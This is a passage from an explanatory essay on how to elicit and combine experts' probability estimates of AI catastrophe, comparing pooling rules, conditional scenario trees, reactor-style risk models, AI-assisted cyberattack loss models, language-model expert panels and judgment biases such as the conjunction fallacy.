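
If n is even, the median is the midpoint of the two middle answers.

The geometric mean of odds, also called logarithmic pooling, starts by turning each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). It multiplies the odds together, takes the n-th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

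O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The panel's odds are 1/9,999, 1/999, 1/99, 1/19 and 1/3. Their product is about 1.77 × 10⁻¹¹, and its fifth root is 0.0071, or odds of 1 to 141. The pooled probability is therefore 0.70%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five answers | 6.2% | 1% | 0.70% |
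| A answers one in a billion | 6.2% | 1% | 0.07% |
| A answers zero | 6.2% | 1% | 0% |
| A leaves | 7.8% | 3% | 2.0% |
| E answers 50% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.87% |
| E leaves | 1.5% | 0.55% | 0.27% |

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to A's estimate as well as E's, because A's move from 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion counts as a change of five factors of ten. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* considers logarithmic pooling's sensitivity to low probabilities a merit. It is a merit only if A can tell those two probabilities apart, and no test of forecasters has come close to checking whether anyone can.

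If A answers zero, the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the other four believe, and if E also answers 100%, the formula is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore applies it only to people who give every possible outcome a probability above zero. An organiser could replace A's zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. One in a million gives a pooled figure of 0.28%, and one in a trillion gives 0.018%. This would be a problem with the 2022 tournament, where seven forecasts of extinction from AI were zero.

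Carlsmith and 12 reviewers of his argument gave overall probabilities from "over 77%" down to 0.00002%. If "over 77%" counts as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is 15.9% (about one in six), their median 3.5%, and their geometric mean of odds 1.4% (about one in seventy). Leaving out Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, raises the geometric mean of odds to 3.5%. Leaving out Soares and Kokotajlo, who gave the two highest, lowers the arithmetic mean to 5.9%.

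### Adding up the parts

The arithmetic mean respects marginal probabilities, so pooling a total gives the same result as pooling its parts and adding them up. Earlier, B and E divided their totals of 0.1% and 25% among four disasters and an "anything else" entry. The means for the five entries add up to 12.55%, which is also the mean of the two totals.

Geometric pooling fails this test. In Dietrich and List's version, the organiser takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, and it combines B's and E's probabilities into 1.8%. With six outcomes, the five causes and no catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe falls to 1.3%. B and E disagree about the causes as well as the total, and each further disagreement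 lowers the result. An organiser could therefore make the risk look smaller by asking about more causes.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only pooling rules that meet two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and if all the experts give the same set of probabilities, pooling must leave it unchanged. Dietrich and List credit this result to work published in 1980 and 1981.

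The first condition can exclude useful information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of asking two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. A professor's answer to the second question may show that their answer to the first shouldn't be trusted, but a rule that pools only the residence answers ignores this. On an AI panel, an expert's breakdown by cause could similarly show that they had misread the question.

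Pooled probabilities can't safely be multiplied together with either kind of average. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% probability, another gives each 90%, and both consider the steps independent. Their probabilities that both steps happen are 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Multiplying the mean for each step, 50% × 50%, gives 25%. Similarly, the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%.

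### Updating before or after pooling

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If everyone receives the same new evidence, the result is the same whether the experts update before or after pooling.

Suppose all five experts see a test result that they consider three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Each expert's odds triple.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
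|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.6% | 13.4% |
| Median | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 2.1% |

An organiser who uses the arithmetic mean can get a higher probability by collecting the answers before releasing the test result rather than after. Dietrich and List give this kind of manipulation as a reason to want external Bayesianity. The median also satisfies external Bayesianity in this example, because tripling everyone's odds leaves C in the middle. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a proof that, under certain technical conditions, every externally Bayesian rule is a form of logarithmic pooling with weights that add up to one.

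*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief (Lohn, 2026), describes external Bayesianity differently, as a guarantee that the order of combining experts' probabilities does not matter. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights does not guarantee this if an organiser combines them in stages. Merging A's with B's, and then the result with C's, gives C half the weight, as it would with the arithmetic mean.

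External Bayesianity also assumes that the experts agree on how strongly the evidence points to catastrophe and that their weights stay the same afterwards. Neither assumption suits B and E, who gave probabilities of 20% and 80% that testers would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. If testers do, E will have predicted it better, and someone who trusted the two equally should now trust E four times as much as B. Their updated probabilities of catastrophe are 0.4% and 30%, and the mean with the new weights is 24.1%. Pooling all their probabilities first and then updating gives the same result. The arithmetic mean therefore passes the test when its weights are updated for how well each expert predicted the evidence.

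No pooling formula can both respect marginal probabilities and be externally Bayesian, according to work by O'Hagan and colleagues cited in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). The paper also cites a reply from the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek, who questioned whether these properties matter. A pooled figure isn't any one person's belief, so it need not follow the rules for one person's beliefs. That seems right for a figure that only describes a panel's views, but less so for one that a government plans to act on and update for years.

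### When agreement should make the figure more extreme

All three averages lie between the lowest and highest answers. That can be a mistake when each expert knows something the others don't. If several climate experts start from a low probability and each raises it to 90% because of different private evidence, Dietrich and List point out that the group's probability should be above 90%. They recommend multiplying in such cases. For experts with a common prior and independent evidence, the formula is:

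combined odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × … × (oₙ / prior odds)

Each bracket measures how far one expert's private evidence has moved their estimate. This calculation gives the 3.2% that B and E, starting from a shared 1%, would have agreed on under Aumann's conditions.

Multiplication is very sensitive to the prior. If A to E had all started with a prior of 1%, their answers would combine to 0.17%. If they had started at 0.1%, the same answers would combine to 95%, because C, D and E would each have found strong evidence of danger and only A would have found evidence against it. If they had started at 50%, the result would be about 1 in 56 billion. An organiser can't use the formula without knowing the experts' priors.

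Extremizing is a simpler adjustment that moves a pooled figure away from 50%. It raises the geometric mean of odds to a power γ greater than one:

extremized odds = O^γ

A γ of 1.5 lowers the panel's pooled probability from 0.70% to 0.06%, and a γ of 2.5 lowers it to about 1 in 240,000. The adjustment makes sense if each expert holds separate evidence and has been suitably cautious about it.

Extremizing, which moves a pooled probability further from 50%, can also move it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Lohn gives the example of two hypothetical experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent, the combined figure is 4.2%, lower than either answer, but that calculation assumes that both experts started from 50%. If both had started from 10%, their evidence would point towards catastrophe and the combined figure would be 28%. Extremizing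 would still lower the pooled probability, because it is below 50%.

Experts who have read the same arguments don't supply the separate evidence that would justify extremizing. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe two evaluations of an AI model, each covering 20 tasks. The model fails 12 tasks in one and 18 in the other. Multiplying the two resulting distributions for the failure rate is equivalent to observing 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is correct if the tasks were all different. Geometric pooling is equivalent to observing 15 failures in 20, which avoids counting overlapping tasks twice.

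Most of what AI researchers know about catastrophe is shared, as in the overlapping tasks. The participants in the 2023 collaboration, for example, knew one another's arguments and differed mainly in interpretation. In such cases, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling without making the result more extreme, and Lohn recommends the same for experts who have reviewed the same articles. Employees of AI companies may have seen unpublished test results, which would justify some adjustment, but nobody has measured how much.

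Overconfidence further weakens the case for extremizing. Tammet and colleagues show that if two experts have independent evidence but each reports double the log-odds their evidence justifies, the plain geometric mean of their odds is exactly right when the prior is 50%. An organiser who extremized their answers would mistake the exaggeration for evidence and end up too far from 50%.

### How the rules did on resolved forecasts

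*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that linear pooling (averaging the probabilities) often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely, but that logarithmic pooling (taking the geometric mean of the odds) typically does even better on real forecasts. Its evidence is a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, who tested several rules on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version, which moves the result closer to 0 or 1, had the best Brier score.

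A later comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
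| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The rules rank in the same order in every column, but the choice of rule matters less than giving more weight to recent forecasts. Even the arithmetic mean did better with those weights than the geometric mean of odds did without them.

In the Metaculus data, the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean on both scores. The Brier result is slightly surprising, because that score has a natural link to the arithmetic mean. Someone with no idea whether to trust B or E could toss a coin to choose whose probability to report. Reporting the arithmetic mean of the two, 12.55%, beats the coin toss's expected Brier score by 0.0155 whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other report guarantees as large an improvement. The geometric mean of odds has the same property under the log score.

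The geometric mean of odds may do better partly because it usually gives more extreme figures than the arithmetic mean, which helps when a crowd's forecasts are too close to 50%. A further test on Metaculus questions used the best extremizing factor for each rule. The two rules then tied on the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds did slightly better on the log score.

Extremizing had mixed results. With recent forecasts weighted more, an extremizing factor (γ) of 2.5 improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. A factor of 1.5 worked better on a later set of questions. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suits one period may fail in the next, and for catastrophes there is no earlier period from which to choose one.

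These comparisons provide little evidence about very small probabilities. The Metaculus comparison used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so neither A's answer nor B's could have appeared in it. In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver used probabilities between 5% and 95% and found the two means about equally accurate, as one would expect, since they rarely differ by much in that range. When applied to the panel, the rules differ most in how they treat an answer like A's, which has hardly been tested.

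A researcher could run a better test without waiting for a catastrophe by collecting 100 unrelated questions that resolve within a year, such as whether particular dams or banks will fail, and keeping only those on which experts' answers are spread like the panel's. About six of the events should happen if the arithmetic mean is right, and fewer than one if the geometric mean of odds is right. With three events as the dividing line, the researcher would pick the wrong rule no more than about one time in 20. The result would show which rule suits wide disagreement about rare events in general, though not necessarily about AI.

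### Whether to combine at all

Some specialists in elicitation would not calculate any of these averages. In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says it is generally better to display the range of expert judgment. If experts use very different models of how the world works, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. Keith raised the issue in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), writing about climate research, where he and Morgan had collected experts' judgments.

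The objection fits AI well, since B expects safety by default and E expects catastrophe. The mean of their probabilities, 12.55%, follows from neither model, and a policy designed for it might not suit the world that either expects.

The mean also depends on which experts are invited. If the organiser invites four more people who reason exactly as B does, the mean falls from 12.55% to 4.25% and the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.8% to 0.26%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The number of experts who hold a view is a poor measure of how likely it is to be right, especially in a field where people choose their jobs partly because of their views on the risk.

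Morgan adds that nobody should feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model, one in which doubling the input doesn't double the output. Suppose B's 0.1% and E's 25% were risks per decade, and a planner wanted the risk over ten decades. Averaging the two risks first gives 74%, while calculating each expert's ten-decade risk and then averaging gives 48%. The planner should run the model separately for each expert and combine the results only at the end, if at all.

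An average can hide disagreement that matters to policy. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan gives the example of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. Experts' individual probabilities of its collapse gave a very different impression than consensus statements often do. Morgan advised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to record its authors' individual judgments before they began working on a joint one.

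The reply is that a finance minister must still decide whether to fund a safety programme, and either choice gives some weight to each expert. Refusing to calculate an average only hides those weights. In principle, the minister could treat the experts' answers as evidence and update on them using Bayes' rule. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling and see its appeal, but it requires the probability of every possible set of answers, both if a catastrophe is coming and if it is not. They doubt that anyone could supply these probabilities.

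A more modest approach is to keep the models separate and make the weights explicit. Tammet and colleagues show that a weighted arithmetic mean is exact when one of several alternatives is true and the weights are their probabilities. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%.

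Suppose A, B and C think safety is the default, and D and E think catastrophe is. People within each camp have the same arguments and roughly the same model, so the geometric mean of their odds is a reasonable summary. It gives 0.1% for the first camp and 11.7% for the second. The minister then has to decide how likely each camp's model is to be right.

| Weight on the second camp | Pooled probability |
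|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 10.5% |

If the programme is worth funding whenever the risk exceeds 1%, the minister only has to decide whether the second camp has at least an 8% chance of being right, not choose an exact weight. That is still a hard judgment, but the minister should make it, and an organiser who publishes only the 6.2% average makes it for them. A weakness of this method is that experts don't always fall into clear camps, and C could belong in either.

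### What to publish with a pooled figure

Readers can choose their own weights only if they can see the individual answers. A small panel should publish all of them, without names if necessary. A large panel should publish at least the number of respondents and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and preferably the anonymous data. Both should publish the experts' reasons beside their numbers, because without the reasons readers can't tell which camp an answer comes from.

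The organiser should also name the formula and any weights, say how it handled zeros, and give the result under at least one other formula. It matters as well whether the experts answered before or after a discussion, since that affects how much of their information they shared. For the invented panel, a usable summary would be:

Five experts answered privately after an anonymous discussion. Their probabilities were 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25%. With equal weights, the median is 1%, the arithmetic mean is 6.2% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.7%. Three experts think catastrophe would require a long series of failures, and the other two think it is the default outcome.

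## Using agreed scenarios to structure the estimate

Agreed scenarios can help an organiser find which beliefs lead experts to different probabilities. A list of their probabilities doesn't show this, even with reasons attached. The organiser can treat each scenario as a branch and ask every expert how likely the branch is and how likely a catastrophe would be on it, then see where the answers diverge.

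The law of total probability puts the pieces back together. For a catastrophe C and scenarios S₁ to Sₙ,

P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ)

P(S₁) is the weight of the first branch, and P(C | S₁) is the conditional probability of catastrophe on that branch. The rule holds only if exactly one of the scenarios will happen. The scenarios in the planners' sets overlap and leave out some possibilities, so they don't meet this condition. An organiser can still write a question with exactly one right answer about whatever distinguishes the scenarios, such as how capable AI systems will be at the end of 2030.

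### Slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did something close to this between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its members estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for the experts:

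| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The branches describe AI in 2030, so progress in the slow branch could still speed up later in the century. Nearly all of that branch's 2% falls after 2030, and some of it presumably comes from futures where this happens.

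The institute's summary gives medians but not the spread of answers. A median of 10% could come from experts who nearly all answered between 5% and 20%, or from experts whose answers ranged from 0.1% to 90%. The written reasons suggest that experts still disagreed a good deal within each branch. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt protective rules. Carlsmith and the superforecasters had disagreed about much the same question.

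The panel also disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Experts who attributed more to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the routes without AI substantial risks too. Two experts could therefore expect the same number of deaths and still give different conditional probabilities.

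A world with rapid AI progress by 2030 probably differs from a slow one in other ways, such as how fiercely companies and countries compete. Those differences may account for part of the gap between 2% and 10%, so the gap also doesn't measure what a government would gain by slowing AI down.

One of the survey's other questions will allow a partial check. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In 2032, anyone can compare the actual figure with the forecast for whichever scenario came true. The forecast for the other scenario will never be tested, which is a drawback of all conditional forecasts.

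Each expert must also give a probability for each scenario, or branch weight, before the table can be combined into a single probability. The panel's first survey doesn't contain these weights, because its 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are forecasts of panelists' votes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when the rapid scenario would arrive, which is the right kind of question for eliciting a weight. The moderate scenario would still need its own weight and conditional probability. The organiser also has to calculate the total separately for each expert, because medians across experts needn't obey the law of total probability.

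### What shared conditional probabilities can settle

Suppose two experts both accept the panel's 2% and 10% for 2100 and, to keep the example simple, treat any progress short of rapid as slow. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the second gives it 60%. Their totals are

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

The two experts' odds on rapid progress differ by a factor of 13.5, but their overall probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of only 2.4. Whatever weights they give the scenarios, each overall probability must lie between 2% and 10%, so the two can differ by at most a factor of five. By 2031 they will know which scenario happened, and if they have learned nothing else, they will assign the same probability to catastrophe.

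B and E share no such figures. The following answers would produce their totals of 0.1% and 25%:

| | Rapid progress by 2030 | Catastrophe if progress is rapid | Catastrophe otherwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| E | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |

If B adopted E's 60% alone, B's total would rise to 0.35%. If B instead kept the 10% and adopted E's two conditional probabilities, it would rise to 12.5%. The pace of progress therefore accounts for a factor of 2 to 3.5 in the 250-fold gap, depending on which change comes first, and the rest comes from the conditional probabilities. Averaged over both orders on a logarithmic scale, pace explains about 18% of the disagreement. An organiser who saw this table would ask B and E to discuss what they expect to happen after AI systems overtake people instead of AI timelines.

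That question can become a further split, for instance into futures where a serious AI accident leads to effective regulation and futures where it doesn't. But each split requires more estimates. Five yes-or-no questions produce 32 branches, and a complete tree then needs 63 numbers from every expert, 31 for the forks and 32 for the chance of catastrophe at the end of each branch. Only a few splits are practical, so the organiser has to choose them carefully.

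### Choosing the branches

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find splits that matter. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that would substantially change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then made the same kinds of estimates for each event that participants in the 2023 collaboration had made for cruxes.

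The researchers scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change a forecaster's mind, as a percentage of the highest possible score. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.34% |
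| Will AI systems deprive many people in some country of assets, votes or movement by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Will a project to align superintelligent AI succeed? (best of the popular questions) | 0.28% |
| Will machines reach parity with human intelligence? (popular question) | 0.14% |

The last row shows why splitting by capability alone is risky. These eight superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical of the risk, expected to learn little from machines matching human intelligence and much more from actual harm and a failed response. The specialists tended to care more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned their systems. A tree for a mixed panel probably needs at least one split that each group finds informative. The scores are too rough to rank individual questions, because they come from only eight forecasters who made many of these judgments very quickly, but a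 gap as large as that between 6.34% and 0.14% is less likely to be due to chance.

### Event trees in reactor safety

Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of rare disasters branch by branch since the 1970s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst coolant pipe, and forks at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces it back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

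Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the other, and the power supply has a 1% chance. The fault tree gives 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, for both pumps failing and about 1.25% for the cooling failing, so the power supply causes most of the risk. The event tree combines this 1.25% with the other steps. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the containment building fails in 10% of the cases where cooling fails, radioactive material is released about once in 800,000 years. Nobody had to guess that figure directly, and an engineer who doubts it can say which input is wrong.

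Engineers can test pumps thousands of times, but some parts of a reactor accident have no such record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, assessed five American plants. It traced accidents from their first cause through core damage and the release of radioactive material to the harm outside the plant. *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* explains that the project used expert judgment for important issues that trees, statistics and computer simulation could not resolve. The project involved several hundred experts and took several years. Critics had complained about how risk analysts used expert opinion, and *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) sets out the principles the project adopted in response, which included choosing experts with diverse views, training them to avoid common biases and documenting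 the results completely.

Estimating the probability of a reactor accident was easier than estimating that of an AI catastrophe would be, for two reasons. Experts filled gaps in trees that were otherwise based on data, whereas in a tree for AI takeover they would have to supply nearly every number. Engineers could also list most of the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision processes and can fail in ways that hide the error, so a list made in advance is much less likely to be complete.

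### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most developed attempt to apply this approach to AI concerns cybercrime. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model has four parameters:

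expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the loss would rise to about $51 million, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.1. A defender who looked only at the success rate would see it rise from 2% to 3% and miss most of the change.

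The researchers first used incident reports, case studies and statistics on past attacks to estimate each parameter for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They also checked whether expert reviewers were paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

To estimate how the parameters change as AI improves, the researchers used two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty, picked five and asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve. The experts then estimated how many gangs would attack, given that system, and how often they would succeed. Each task therefore works like a branch, with the advantage that anyone can find out which branch the world is on by testing the latest AI system. The study assumed that the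 best system solved 55% of Cybench. By the end of 2025 the top score was 82%, and an analyst could update the estimate by moving along the same scale, without reconvening the panel. However, the benchmarks cover some steps of an attack poorly, including tricking people into giving up passwords.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They used the IDEA protocol for one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. That model alone required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each best guess and range. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew one value for every parameter and multiplied the values. Each draw used only one expert's answers, so that one person's high answers and another's low ones would not cancel out.

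Splitting the estimate showed where the experts disagreed. Their answers varied far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than on probabilities of success. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The wider spread on quantities may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Splitting the estimate also exposed a probable mistake. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently without taking that estimate into account.

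In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce it. Language models, rather than human experts, had estimated the effect of AI in both. The language models often gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. This illustrates why Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

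The method is harder to use for harms closer to the catastrophe in the panel's question. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on biological weapons have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have never occurred. For a loss of control over AI, there is no level of risk without AI to start from. Jackson and colleagues describe another framework that sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each, and the evidence on takeover may not support more precision than that.

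### Language models in place of experts

Asking people for hundreds of numbers is slow and expensive. A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the panel with language models. They gave five copies of a model different professional personas, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and had another copy run a Delphi study with them.

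Nobody can check the resulting risk estimates directly, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on numbers they knew. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the simulated panel the other systems' scores and asked for the missing one. On three benchmarks, estimates from two leading 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They missed by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, while always guessing the average of the other scores would have missed by 12 to 20. When the researchers concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the benchmarks fell below zero, so the estimates had relied on prior information about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers. The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses, and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

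Filling in a missing score among many similar ones is far easier than estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. A second set of tests, which compared simulated panels with human ones, is closer to the harder task.

| Human study | What the experts estimated | How the simulated panels compared |
|---|---|---|
| Malware development | Chance that criminals succeed with AI help | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, and the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 |
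| Ransomware against small companies | The parameters in Murray and colleagues' model | Close on probabilities, further apart on numbers of attackers and attempts |
| Melting ice sheets | Contribution to sea level up to the year 2300 | About half the human median for 2050 under high warming, and less agreement between models for later dates |

The simulated panels did best on questions with readily available data and worst on questions about distant dates or open-ended quantities. Estimating the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is more like the questions they did worst on.

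Simulated experts are more useful for finding faults in a question. In the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the average payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied it by 30% and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the simulated experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimate then came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could test a draft question about catastrophe in the same way before giving it to human experts.

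The method measures disagreement poorly. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average. After one round of feedback the gap was 0.5 points, although no persona had any private knowledge. Answers from the same persona on two different models remained more than 4 points apart. The variety among the personas was mostly superficial, and the final spread was a poor measure of how uncertain the answer was.

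The same problem is much larger when the question is about catastrophe. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models the AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
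| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

The models came from 33 developers, yet their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Models released after early March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect human writing about the risk, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An organiser who replaced A to E with five language models would probably get five answers near 10%, with little disagreement to locate using the branches, and could mistake them for a consensus.

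### Vivid stories seem too likely

Branches can also distort the judgment of the people who use them. A detailed scenario is easier to imagine than a bare outcome, so people tend to judge it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting conference in July 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion, an example of the conjunction fallacy.

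Scenario planners add this kind of detail on purpose, because a story about an arms race, a stolen model and a failed shutdown holds a minister's attention better than "AI systems take power". For elicitation, the organiser should cut each branch down to the condition that defines it and leave the story in the background material. A useful check is to give half the experts the bare version and the other half the full story. If the full story gets the higher probability, the detail has inflated it, and the organiser should use the answers to the bare version.

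### Long lists of causes inflate the total

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler found a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked one group how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other people judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. In support theory, a judged probability depends on how much support comes to mind for a hypothesis, s(A), and for its alternative, s(B):

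judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the scenarios that make up a catastrophe brings more support for it to mind. Suppose an expert starts with one unit of support for catastrophe and nine for safety, and answers 10%. If reading a list of four disasters doubles the support for catastrophe, the answer becomes 2/11, or 18%, without any new evidence. If the organiser also lists four ways people could prevent a catastrophe, and this doubles the support for safety, the answer returns to 10%.

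Detailed scenarios can inflate experts' probabilities too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the different outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among those who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, although they were otherwise the better forecasters. The open-minded experts an organiser would most want on a panel may therefore be the most easily swayed by a long list of disasters.

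As a simple precaution, the organiser can ask for the total probability before anyone sees the branches. If E first answers 25% and later gives causes whose probabilities add up to 35%, the organiser can show E both figures and ask which one needs to change. Forcing the branch weights to add up to 100% also helps, but an expert can still raise the conditional probability of catastrophe on every branch at once. To guard against this, the organiser should describe routes to safety in as much detail as routes to disaster.

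### Missing branches go unnoticed

Leaving a cause off the list has the opposite effect. *Fault Trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes an experiment in which people saw a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and a seventh for all other problems. People attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh. Another group saw the tree without three of the named branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Professional mechanics also failed to allow properly for the missing causes.

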